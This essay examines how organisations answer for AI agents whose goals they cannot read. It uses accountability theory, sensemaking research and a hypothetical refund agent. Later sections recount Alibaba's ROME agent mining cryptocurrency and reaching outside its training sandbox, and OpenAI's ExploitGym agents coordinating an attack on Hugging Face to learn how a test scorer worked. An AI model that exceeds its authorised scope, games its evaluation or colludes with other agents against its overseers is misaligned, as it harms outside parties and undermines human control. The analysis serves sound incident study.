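# Accountability for autonomous agents whose purposes the deploying organisation cannot read

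## What it means to answer for an agent whose purpose is unclear

An AI agent is a computer program that works on a task by taking actions. Its language model plans a step, carries it out through a tool such as an e-mail account, a payment system or a command line, takes in the result and plans again. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use this loop to distinguish an agent from a language model that only responds to a prompt.

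Running in a loop makes agents useful because nobody has to approve each step. It also means an agent can do something nobody asked for, and the people who deployed it may find out only afterwards. They then have to explain it to a customer, an auditor, a regulator or a judge. Often they can show exactly what the agent did but not what it was trying to achieve.

Usually one organisation, the developer, trains the model or builds the agent, and another, the deployer, puts the agent to work and gives it access to systems. One company can be both.

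### Accountability as a relationship

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability. A narrow definition from public administration is more useful here. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which was written about the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

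The forum is whoever has the right to demand the account, such as a manager, a regulator, a court, a parliament or an injured party. The consequences can be as formal as a fine or as informal as bad publicity, and the forum may also approve of what it hears. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. He does not count transparency as accountability, because an organisation can publish every record it holds and never face anyone with the standing to question it.

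Causing an outcome is different from being accountable for it. An agent's command, a customer's complaint and a payment system without a spending limit can all cause the same bad refund, but a complaint cannot be held accountable. People can also be accountable for things they did not cause, as when a minister answers to parliament for officials she has never met.

Liability is a legal duty, usually to pay for harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often conflate responsibility with liability, and that focusing on who must compensate draws attention away from other parts of responsibility, such as answerability. An insurer can settle a claim without anyone explaining anything, and courts have their own ways of deciding who is bound by a program that has no intentions. Blame is one verdict a forum may reach after hearing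 the account, but the forum may equally conclude that the deployer took every sensible precaution.

### One refund and three purposes

An article on ITWeb, a South African technology news site, describes a hypothetical agent that reads a customer's complaint, interprets the returns policy, pays a refund and closes the case within seconds. Finance later discovers that the purchase fell outside the refund window and that the customer never sent the item back. The article also gives "Resolve customer complaints quickly" as an example of an instruction that sounds clear in a meeting but leaves a good deal open in practice.

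Suppose that this was the agent's instruction, and add one assumption. The developer trained the agent on the ratings that customers gave after each conversation, so that behaviour which earned high ratings became more likely. Suppose also that the agent now closes a steady trickle of cases by granting refunds outside the policy. Someone who asks about its purpose could mean any of these:

- The **assigned purpose** is what the deployer asked or authorised the agent to achieve. Here it is the quick resolution of complaints, within the returns policy. The wording does not settle whether "resolve" means explaining the policy, offering a replacement or paying, nor what gives way when speed conflicts with fraud prevention.
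- The **trained objective** is what the training process rewarded, which in this case was customer ratings. Nobody at the shop chose it, and perhaps nobody there knows about it. A customer who receives money he had no claim to will probably leave a good rating. One who receives a correct and polite refusal may not.
- The **pursued goal** is the outcome that best explains what the agent did in a given run. People have to infer it from behaviour. If the agent pays angry customers and patiently explains the policy to calm ones, then "keep the customer happy" explains the pattern better than "apply the policy" does.

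Most of the time nobody would notice a difference. Refunding a customer with a valid claim follows the policy, earns a good rating and closes the complaint quickly. The policy conflicts with the other two only when it requires a refusal, so a deployer that tests the agent on ordinary complaints will see an agent that does its job. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from driving. A self-driving car can brake, merge and yield faultlessly and still fail to follow its driver's plan, which was to get home safely rather than quickly.

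### What a forum does with a purpose

A forum can judge a refund wrong without knowing why the agent paid it, and some remedies require only that judgement. Cranefield and Oren list the remedies that people expect when a service fails: redress, sanctions, compensation and a guarantee that the failure will not happen again. The shop can write off the money or try to recover it whatever the agent's purpose was. Sanctions and guarantees are harder because at least three candidate goals fit the refund that finance discovered, and each leads to a different forecast of the agent's behaviour and a different repair.

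| Candidate goal | Where to expect the next bad refund | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Close cases fast | Wherever paying ends the conversation sooner than explaining | A new instruction under which a case counts as resolved only if the outcome fits the policy |
| Earn high ratings | With angry customers, even where a refusal would be quicker | Retraining or a different model; new wording alone may do little |
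| Apply the policy, but with a wrong purchase date | Wherever the order record is incomplete | A correction to the order data |

Who is at fault also depends on what the agent was doing. If it was trying to close cases fast, finance will want to question the manager who set a speed target without limits. If it was trying to earn ratings, the developer's choice of reward and the deployer's failure to ask about it are both in question. If it was working from a wrong date, the team that connected the order database may be at fault. A forum that cannot tell which of these happened has little basis for deciding who is responsible, and no basis for believing a promise that it won't happen again.

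An organisation also answers to several forums at once, each of which wants different information and judges by its own standard. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. Finance wants to know how much more money is at risk, while a consumer regulator might care more that the calm customers were refused when the angry ones were paid.

A sensible deployer would start by putting a cap in the payment system, which works against all three candidate goals. The ITWeb article recommends this because telling an agent to respect a spending limit offers little protection if the connected system lets it spend more. This is a good objection to the argument so far, but a cap only covers the channel that somebody thought of. An agent that works for ratings and can no longer pay out may start promising vouchers or waiving delivery fees, and the shop is unlikely to cap those unless it has some idea of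 what the agent is working towards.

### A complete log and an unclear purpose

An organisation trying to work out an agent's purpose would naturally look in the action log, the record of the agent's commands, file changes and messages. In May 2026 researchers, company staff and officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The companion report to their published consensus, which covers managing the risks of agents, treats auditability and legibility as separate principles. An agent is auditable if authorised people can reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions. It is legible if deployers, users and affected outsiders can understand how it came to act as it did, including its planning, its choice of tools and the steps in between.

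The refund agent could easily pass an audit. Its log might be complete, showing that it opened the complaint, looked up the order, read the policy, issued the refund and closed the case, with a time and an amount at every step. But every row of the table above would lead to the same log.

A log records what happened, but a claim about purpose also concerns what would have happened if circumstances had been different. Under a definition that Baum and colleagues take from the philosophy of control, a system responds to a given reason only if a change in that reason would have changed what the system did. The log of one refund cannot show whether the agent would have refused a calmer customer, or whether it would have paid if no rating had been at stake. A thousand logs might show this if the complaints happened to vary in the right ways, and a tester can deliberately vary one thing at a time.

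A deployer may also have the agent's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers or acts. The companion report recommends that developers log this text, including the plans that the agent rejected. The text helps, but if the agent writes that the customer is upset and a refund would resolve the matter, that fits the speed explanation and the ratings explanation equally well. Research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also suggests that this text does not always match the reasoning that produced the result. So an explanation that people can follow does not by itself make the agent's purpose legible, if legible means that the responsible people can identify the goal the agent is pursuing and check it against evidence.

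The companion report states a related limit. Its controls are for compromised, misused or malfunctioning agents, and it does not cover agents that work exactly as their builders designed them and effectively pursue the wrong goal. The refund agent may well be one of these, since it need not have a fault.

Cranefield and Oren, following the political scientist Andreas Schedler, distinguish two meanings of "account". An account can be a financial record kept to a set standard, or a story that excuses or justifies what was done. An action log is an account of the bookkeeping kind. When a forum asks for the story, the deployer's staff have to put one together afterwards from the log and their own guesses, which organisation theorists call sensemaking. The staff also have an interest in how the story comes out.

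### Whether anyone is left to answer

Some philosophers have argued that there may be nobody who can justly answer for machines like this. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that we may hold a person responsible only for what she controls, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. He argues that the operating manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the maker to the user, because the user can learn from it what the machine will do. For example, someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

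Learning machines upset this arrangement because nobody can write the manual. A neural network stores what it has learnt in numerical weights that people cannot read directly and can only probe with tests. A machine that learns by trial and error must also make errors. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a costly meeting. The manufacturer can truthfully reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Nobody had enough control over what the lift did to be justly held responsible, and this is called the responsibility gap.

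Matthias had in mind machines that go on learning while they work. His argument applies to the refund agent even if it doesn't, because his point about unreadable weights still holds. Two of his other steps look weaker. In a footnote he concedes that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he sets this aside as a different point, though for a forum it is close to the main point. He also holds that society cannot do without these machines, which is plausible for planetary exploration, one of his examples, but a shop could have kept its clerks instead of handing refunds to an agent.

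The problem of many hands is almost the reverse, because many people had some control and it is hard to say which of them should answer. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described it in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. The other three are treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, later returned to all four. In the refund case, the person who configured the agent, the team that connected it to the payment system, the manager who approved its use and the developer who chose the ratings all had some control, and each may have acted reasonably.

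*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge. The paper leaves open whether the owner should answer for this, having set no access controls, or the developers of the agent framework, who gave the agent unrestricted access to a command line. It adds that responsibility becomes even more diffuse when agents trigger each other's actions.

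Forums have long dealt with the problem of many hands, though, and Bovens sorts their methods into four. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Bovens finds the individual method the fairest. Courts and regulators often prefer to go after the organisation, because they then don't have to establish who did what. This approach carries over fairly easily to agents. A regulator can call the shop to account before anyone has worked out whether the manager or the payments team was at fault, and leave the shop to sort that out internally.

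Baum and colleagues reply to Matthias in a way that supports this approach. They argue that whoever delegates to an agent owes an account of what it does, regardless of fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They call this strict moral answerability. The deployer chose the task, which systems the agent could reach, and when the agent had to stop and hand over to a person. Matthias may be right that nobody controlled the particular refund, but the deployer controlled the conditions under which the agent could grant it. The duty to explain is also not a punishment, so the injustice that worried Matthias need not arise unless the forum then imposes a penalty out of proportion to the fault.

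Accountability for such an agent depends heavily on decisions that people make before it runs. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the technical side. Execution records can help trace an outcome through a system, but they cannot settle responsibility on their own. Before deployment, people have to decide and document what is foreseeable, who has authority and who owes what to whom. A shop that never wrote down whether its agent could make exceptions to the returns policy will have trouble showing that the agent exceeded its authority.

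*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), which draws on the views of people who work in AI governance, describes regulators who hold deployers responsible and practitioners who say deployers struggle to oversee every agent and its decisions. Some of these practitioners fear agents that keep setting themselves new tasks with no clear human owner to switch them off. A company in that position is formally responsible for its agents but can explain very little about what they are doing.

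The deployer also cannot simply ask the agent about its purpose, as a manager would ask an employee. Baum and colleagues point out that a manager can check whether a subordinate sees why a rule matters, and can correct her if she has misread it. An agent has no professional upbringing to draw on, and a conversation may not change how it is disposed to act. Strict answerability therefore settles only who has to appear before the forum. The deployer can always say why it gave the agent access to the payment system, but may still have no good answer when finance asks why the agent made a payment.

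### Goals without minds

A deployer can attribute a goal to an agent without believing that the agent has a mind. Reid and colleagues use words such as "planning" and "pursuing objectives" for patterns of behaviour and their effects, and state that they do not mean to imply human-like understanding or intent. Saying that an agent pursues a goal describes its behaviour in the same way, and a deployer should keep that description only if it predicts what the agent will do with the next angry customer. Matthias observes that we have a similar difficulty with other people. We cannot look into their heads, so we rely on examinations, tests and long observation to infer what they know and intend.

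Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, go considerably further. They argue that a society could make an AI system itself open to sanctions, or able to enter contracts, without first deciding whether it is conscious. Their model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship when its owner is out of reach. The proposal makes most sense for the agents they mainly have in mind, those with no owner or an owner nobody can identify. The refund agent has a deployer, so Nissenbaum's warning about the computer as scapegoat seems more relevant. "The agent was trying to please customers" may be accurate, but the shop still has to explain why it let the agent issue refunds unchecked.

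## How organisations explain unexpected events: Bhopal and Alibaba's ROME agent

When the shop's staff piece together an account of a bad refund, they are doing what the organisation theorist Karl Weick called sensemaking. He developed his theory from cases such as chemical plants and forest fires, long before anyone deployed an AI agent. It gives reasons to expect such accounts to go wrong in particular ways.

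### Seven properties of sensemaking

Weick (1995) described seven properties of sensemaking. *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) explains each property before applying it to AI. The table adds an example from the refund case.

| Property | What it means | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | People favour accounts that let them keep a good opinion of themselves | The manager who wrote the instruction would rather find a fault in the model |
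| Social context | The audience people expect shapes what they conclude | Staff who expect an auditor look for a missing control |
| Retrospection | People look back from the present, and present concerns decide which past events they pick out | The agent's speed looked like good service until finance found the loss |
| Enactment | People's own actions produce part of the situation they then interpret | Staff cut the refund limit and then have to explain how the agent behaves under the new one |
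| Ongoing activity | People are always in the middle of something, and interruptions and moods affect what they recall | An angry call from a director brings earlier failures to mind |
| Extracted cues | A small detail comes to stand for the whole event | The words "customer upset" in the log become the explanation |
| Plausibility over accuracy | People stop searching when an account is good enough to act on | The first explanation that suggests a repair ends the inquiry |

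Weick did not think people should always insist on accuracy, because nobody can take in all the available information or tell, at the moment of deciding, whether a perception will prove accurate. A shop that must decide this afternoon whether to switch the agent off needs an account that fits the known facts and suggests what to do. But finance also has to decide who was at fault, and an account good enough for the first decision may lead it to blame the wrong person.

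*Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations* (Weick, 1988) describes enactment in two steps. People single out part of what is happening, guided by what they already believe. They then act on that part and change it, often bringing it closer to what they believed. Suppose a control-room gauge shows an unexpected rise in temperature. The operator may tap the gauge, call a supervisor, walk out to the tank or carry on with his tea break. His choice partly determines what he has to interpret next. If the tank goes on heating during his break, he returns to a different problem from the one the gauge first showed.

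Weick is concerned with what people take tanks and valves to mean, though he accepts that the objects themselves are real. From episodes like this, people build what he calls a cause map, a set of if-then beliefs about which actions lead to which results, and they use it to interpret the next episode.

### What people noticed at Bhopal

In December 1984 methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal and killed thousands of people. Under the plant's manual, operators were to dump the gas into a spare tank if they could not stop a leak. In cases the manual did not cover, the situation was to determine the appropriate action. Weick objects that people often discover what is appropriate only by acting and watching what happens. Acting can make a crisis worse, while waiting is safer but leaves them without an understanding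 of it.

Paul Shrivastava, another scholar of the disaster, treats the leak as its trigger. Weick starts earlier, when workers cleaning a pipe failed to insert a slip blind, a plate that blocks the flow. Water backed up into the storage tank and started a chemical reaction. The mistake was small, but it affected a large quantity of the chemical because the plant stored it in 60-ton tanks rather than 55-gallon drums. Weick then asks why people did not notice in time what was happening, and identifies commitment, capacity and expectations as influences.

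**Commitment.** People explain minor, reversible acts casually, if at all. When an act is public, hard to undo and freely chosen, they have more at stake and build a stronger justification for it. That justification can help them make sense of a confusing situation, but over time it becomes an assumption that nobody examines.

At Bhopal, management had chosen to keep the dangerous process secret, partly to avoid alarming people. On the night of the leak, the staff sounded the siren only after gas had begun escaping. They turned it off after five minutes and did not restart it until the gas had been escaping for ninety minutes. Weick argues that the commitment to secrecy blinded them to the value of an alarm. Management had also announced that it had corrected every safety violation listed in a 1982 report. He argues that this led people to take safety for granted, so it later seemed fairly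 safe to save electricity by disconnecting the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool.

Weick's simplest example shows how a public commitment can make people miss contrary evidence. Once people have declared that a working gauge is broken, the last thing they will consider in a crisis is that it works, so an alarming reading looks like further proof of the fault. A deployer could make the same mistake after telling customers that its agent had misread a purchase date. If the agent then makes a bad refund on an order with a correct date, staff may treat it as a separate bug, because linking the two errors would mean withdrawing the announcement. Weick advises finding out who is on record with claims they cannot easily take back, since people have examined those claims least.

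**Capacity.** People tend to notice problems they believe they can do something about. The Bhopal plant had few automatic sensors and relied on workers to notice when their eyes watered, but those in authority paid little attention to this sign. Anyone walking around would have heard rumbling in the tank and seen drops of water near it, but the plant had cut its operating staff from twelve to six per shift, so fewer people were there to do so. The superintendent on duty came from the administrative side. According to workers quoted in the press, he arrived in something of a panic and asked them what to do.

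Union Carbide's top managers assumed that the Bhopal plant was unimportant and spent little on it. Skilled workers became discouraged and left, maintenance got worse, and the plant came to deserve head office's low opinion of it. The original assumption was about business strategy, so safety could decline without anyone deciding that it did not matter.

Weick took these facts from newspaper reports and earlier studies, and he knew the outcome when he wrote. Other explanations would fit some of them. Staff who feared a panic, or feared their managers, might have handled the siren the same way without any blind spot. He accepts that crises have many causes and that he may be exaggerating the role of human action, but he argues that exaggeration helps people find places where they could intervene. The paper is therefore a good source of things to check in an investigation, but it does not establish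 why the Bhopal staff acted as they did.

### Explaining to an audience

A deployer's staff usually work out what happened while someone is demanding an explanation. In *Sensemaking Under Pressure*, Cornelissen (2012) examined how such pressure affects the explanations people give. He analysed the language, particularly the metaphors, of corporate communication professionals who had dealt with anomalous circumstances, and identified three patterns.

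When the professionals felt a strong need for approval, they chose metaphors and cast themselves in a role that matched what others expected. Cornelissen calls this strategic shifting. In the refund case, a manager anxious to satisfy the auditor might start talking about a "gap in the fence", because auditors look for missing controls.

Some professionals knew what others thought but had a strong reason to think the matter through, because of their role or earlier commitments. They tended to use one extended metaphor to reconcile their own view with everyone else's, which he calls framing. The third pattern, narration, appeared when professionals had the job of defining what had happened, past experience did not constrain them and they did not directly know what others thought. They blended several metaphors into a full story that assigned responsibility and recommended what to do.

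How people describe an AI incident matters most when the incident is of a new kind. The first people to describe it have no precedent to follow and often cannot tell who will judge them, so they have a lot of freedom to decide what kind of event it was. The model in *Sensemaking Under Pressure* comes from communication professionals, and engineers may behave differently. Still, people who write about AI incidents routinely borrow words for human wrongdoing, such as "goes rogue" or "escapes", which imply a motive before anyone has found one.

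### The alerts from ROME's training servers

A team affiliated with the Chinese technology group Alibaba built ROME, an AI agent for programming tasks. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which scores for each attempt at a task shape the agent's behaviour, much as customer ratings shaped the refund agent's. During training, an agent is supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems.

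The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how the team met urgently early one morning after Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The alerts included attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing calculations. The training measurements had shown no sign of a problem.

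The team first treated the alerts as an ordinary security incident, caused by either misconfigured network controls or an intruder. Weick's theory makes this choice predictable. Firewalls exist to catch intrusions and forbidden traffic, so a firewall alert already suggested this type of explanation, and the team knew how to deal with a bad setting or an intruder. The explanation was also reasonable, since intruders do break into servers to mine cryptocurrency.

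But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. This made a single break-in a less convincing explanation, although a wrong setting could still have caused them. The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with the agent's training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the logs of those episodes, the team found that the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic. It had opened a connection to a computer outside Alibaba's cloud and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

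This comparison is the strongest evidence in the report because it could have pointed to an intruder instead of the agent. If an intruder had been working independently of the agent, the alerts should also have appeared when the agent was idle or doing something harmless.

Weick's three influences may explain why this team changed its mind when the Bhopal staff did not. As far as the report shows, nobody had publicly committed the team to the intruder explanation, so the team could easily drop it. The team had the capacity to check the explanation because it could compare two sets of records. Its expectations were wrong at first, but it could correct them without the time pressure of a gas leak.

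However, the report is the team's retrospective account of its own logs, whereas outside organisations also examined the records after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It describes an orderly progress from a false lead to the truth, but retrospective accounts tend to read that way however the inquiry went. The team published it as a short passage in a long paper about building agents, not for a forum that could demand answers, so on Bovens's definition it is transparency rather than accountability.

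### What the logs left open

The logs connect the mining to the agent's actions, but they do not show why the agent took them. The team writes that the task prompts had not asked for the behaviour and that the tasks did not require it, and calls the actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" implies that the actions were a means to an end, but a side effect may serve no purpose. The report quotes no reasoning by the agent that would show which description is correct.

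At least four explanations fit the published facts:

- The agent was acquiring money or computing power because these would help with its task. If so, the mining should occur mainly in tasks where more resources would be useful.
- Training had strengthened a habit. Perhaps these actions happened to occur in attempts that scored well, and became more frequent as training went on. The agent need not have been pursuing money in any useful sense.
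- The agent misread its task. For example, an agent asked to investigate suspicious activity on a server might create some in order to have something to investigate. The wording of the affected tasks would help to test this.
- Someone had planted instructions in a file or program that the agent read. The team rules out prompts that asked for mining, but it does not report checking everything else the agent took in. It used malicious files itself when it later built tests to lead agents astray.

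The report also omits who controlled the outside computer and where any mined currency went. It is even unclear which model was acting. The passage about the incident refers only to "the agent". It appears in a section on assembling training data, and for some of that data the team ran several agents built on different language models. But the passage also mentions reinforcement learning, which suggests that the agent was ROME. If another model was responsible, ROME's training cannot explain the behaviour.

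When journalists picked up the story in March 2026, some supplied the missing motive. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) called the mining a "side hustle", a metaphor that presents the agent as an employee earning money in secret. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the incident with safety researchers' old warning that powerful AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals whatever their overall mission. IBTimes Singapore's *Alibaba Built an AI to Write Code* went further, saying that the agent had apparently reasoned that more computing power and money would help it do its job. That may be true, but nothing in the team's account of the incident shows such reasoning. Weick's theory would lead us to expect this kind of detail, since it makes a strange event coherent and easy to retell.

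The story then entered the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. The machine-written entry, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), presents the mining as settled fact and carries a notice that the monitor's contents do not represent the OECD's official views. Its justification for listing the case opens with an unrelated wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot; Axios had mentioned such a lawsuit in passing in its article. The entry summarises press coverage of one team's report, but a later reader could easily mistake it for independent confirmation.

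The team moved quickly to repair the model. It sorted the problems in its logs into three categories: safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. It then built tasks designed to elicit unsafe actions and produced examples of safe behaviour for later training. Axios also reports tighter restrictions on the model. This was sensible, since a developer should not leave an agent mining cryptocurrency while investigating the cause. But the repair is also enactment in Weick's sense. All four explanations are compatible with the mining stopping after retraining, and unless the team kept the earlier model, it can no longer study the behaviour that could have distinguished them. Axios asked the team and Alibaba for comment and got no immediate reply.

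### Explanations that arrive too early

Kaur and colleagues turn each of Weick's seven properties into a claim about how people respond to explanations of AI. Their work concerns systems that make predictions, but two of the claims also apply well to agents. One is that people understand a system less well when they receive an explanation before thinking about the result themselves. The other is that people who already have a plausible explanation tend not to look for the accurate one.

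They illustrate both with a radiologist whose hospital has bought software that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The software highlights the parts of each image that most influenced its answer. In an earlier study of such systems, the highlighted areas included parts of the lungs, but also markers that depended on how the image was taken. These markers correlated with the diagnosis in the training data but had no medical meaning. A radiologist who sees highlighted lungs has a plausible reason to accept the answer and may look no further. If she notices highlights at the edge of the image, she may explain them by deciding that the patient coughed and moved.

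The radiologist is invented, and Kaur and colleagues present the claims as hypotheses for research. They cite experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer, whether or not it was correct. These experiments support the general worry but don't test Weick's reasons for it.

For someone investigating an agent, the chain of thought is the equivalent of the highlighted lungs. It is a fluent story in the agent's own words, available just when the investigator wants one. If the claim about timing is right, investigators should write down the explanations they can think of, and what each would predict, before they read the chain of thought. Kaur and colleagues similarly suggest that each member of a hospital care team review a diagnosis alone before the group discusses it.

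Their other design ideas come from organisations that run dangerous operations with few disasters, such as air traffic control and nuclear power plants. Staff there look for small failures, resist putting a new event into a familiar category and listen to the people closest to the work, who are often junior. An AI system designed this way might show a doctor similar cases that received a different diagnosis, or the factors that mattered least to its answer. Such features take time and attention, so a shop could hardly use them for every refund, but they make more sense for an incident that somebody must explain to a regulator.

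### Coherent accounts and true ones

Weick's theory explains why people accept an account, but it does not address whether the account is true. Schildt, Mantere and Cornelissen (2020) argue in *Power in Sensemaking Processes* that an account seems plausible when people perceive their observations, beliefs and actions as fitting together. People can almost always achieve this by concentrating on what stands out and explaining away the rest, but they can also almost always find contradictions if they look. How hard they look is therefore partly a choice, and people with power can influence it. Managers can supply the premises their subordinates have to work from, discredit a rival interpretation or keep it off the agenda.

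Schildt and colleagues cite research which found that public inquiry reports are also attempts at sensemaking, and that they can restore confidence in established institutions. A regulator may prefer a tidy account of an agent's purpose for the same reason the deployer does, because it allows both of them to close the case.

One account can be better than another even when both are coherent. The ROME team could coherently explain the alerts as the work of an intruder or of the agent, and Weick's theory could describe equally well how the team came to believe either explanation. Comparing timestamps favoured the agent explanation, regardless of how satisfying it was as a story. Weick held that people facing several possible meanings often need clearer priorities rather than more information. That seems right when they disagree about what matters, as when a shop must choose between quick service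 and strict refunds. It was wrong about the alerts, because the team needed one more piece of information and knew where to find it.

The team could in principle test the agent's purpose in the same way, by rerunning the affected tasks with the original model and changing one condition at a time. For instance, they could give the agent more computing power than it could use, or remove a suspect file. If the agent kept mining however much computing power it had, a shortage of processors would be a much less plausible explanation.

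## OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had developed and deployed the agents, and it had their instructions, action logs and chains of thought, so few organisations could be better placed to say what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI first said that they were trying to get the answers to a test. Five weeks later, outside investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

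### The task and the attack

The test, ExploitGym, is a set of hacking exercises that researchers at four institutions designed to measure whether a model can turn a reported software flaw into a working attack (Willison, 2026). An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the target program protects. OpenAI ran the exercises without its usual safeguards against hacking because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

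The fullest account of the agents' instructions and behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that works with AI companies to study their models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. Each agent's assigned purpose was to attack its target through one specified flaw, and its instructions warned that any other route would count as a failure. In many of the exercises, no agent could have achieved this purpose because the specified flaw offered no way to reach the flag. The designers of ExploitGym did not intend this, and they estimate that it affects roughly 30 to 40% of the tasks.

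OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. Late the next day, one that had found its task impossible left a request for help where other agents could read it. By 13 July about 1,200 agents were using that place as an improvised message board and had posted over 70,000 messages and files there. Some 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

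The agents understood their instructions. In the samples that METR checked, they often wrote that their behaviour was unintended, and none concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few refused to take part. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. The agents and OpenAI both knew the assigned purpose, so the goal that needed explaining was the one the agents pursued instead.

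### The first explanation

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and announced the link the next day. In that statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". It said they had inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions and had broken in to get them. OpenAI called its findings preliminary but wrote that all the evidence supported this explanation.

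The explanation that the agents broke in to steal benchmark answers was attractive because it gave them a familiar motive, like that of a student who breaks into a teacher's office before an exam. It also fitted their interest in private datasets and suggested a remedy, which was to keep test answers where agents cannot reach them. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, published the following week, repeated this explanation. But Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for more details, including how the agents had rationalised what they did. OpenAI promised a technical report but did not say when it would appear.

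### What the agents believed about the scorer

The problem with the first explanation is that most of the agents already had the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, and two days before the break-in at Hugging Face, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks without attacking the target. An agent whose only aim was to get the answer could have submitted it and stopped.

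The agents carried on because they thought the flag was not enough. METR found that they expected an automated scorer to read the transcript of each run and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by the wrong route. They had good reason to expect this, since their instructions said that other routes would fail and the published ExploitGym paper described such a check. But OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so any of these agents could have submitted the flag it already had and received full marks.

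The agents were trying to get past a check that did not exist. They attacked Hugging Face in case it held records of other ExploitGym runs, or perhaps part of the scorer, that would show them how to make a flag look honestly earned.

Nobody could have worked out from the agents' actions alone that they were trying to pass the test, because an action points to a goal only in combination with what the agent believed. A refund agent working from a wrong purchase date, for example, looks generous only to someone who does not know the date was wrong. These agents already had the flags they needed to pass, but they misunderstood the scoring and believed they would still fail. An investigator who did not know they had the flags would naturally conclude that they were looking for them. An investigator who knew about the flags, but assumed that the agents understood the scoring, would have to conclude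 that they no longer cared about the test, and might look for a more sinister motive, such as a desire for access for its own sake.

This may have put OpenAI's staff at a disadvantage, because people who knew how the real scorer worked had little reason to suspect that anyone would attack another company to learn about it.

There is good evidence that the agents held the false belief. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of its technical report, reproduces a post warning that the paper called flag capture "NECESSARY NOT SUFFICIENT". The agents' behaviour agrees with their posts and chains of thought, which can misstate what drives a model. The agents called one that had seen its flag by the wrong route "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might show the others how the scorer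 behaved. Agents that thought the flag was enough would have had no reason to do this.

METR also tried to count the agents' motives. It had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most agents joined, and label every reason each one expressed.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
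| Task solutions, or transcripts from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the analysis labelled around 60% of the agents as mainly interested in the scorer and roughly 30% as mainly interested in solutions or transcripts. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. It also considers the two motives hard to separate, because an agent might want another agent's transcript for what it revealed about the scorer. I give much less weight to this split than to the fact that the agents already had their flags.

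Many agents did not clearly know how the attack would help them. The one that took the decisive step into Hugging Face's servers reasoned that even if everything else failed, the logs there might contain something new. Others accepted jobs from fellow agents without thinking much about their own tasks, and one remarked that it had drifted from its original exercise into work for the "swarm". The best short account of what 700 agents were doing is "They wanted to understand the scorer", but for many of them the attack was less deliberate than that suggests.

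### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

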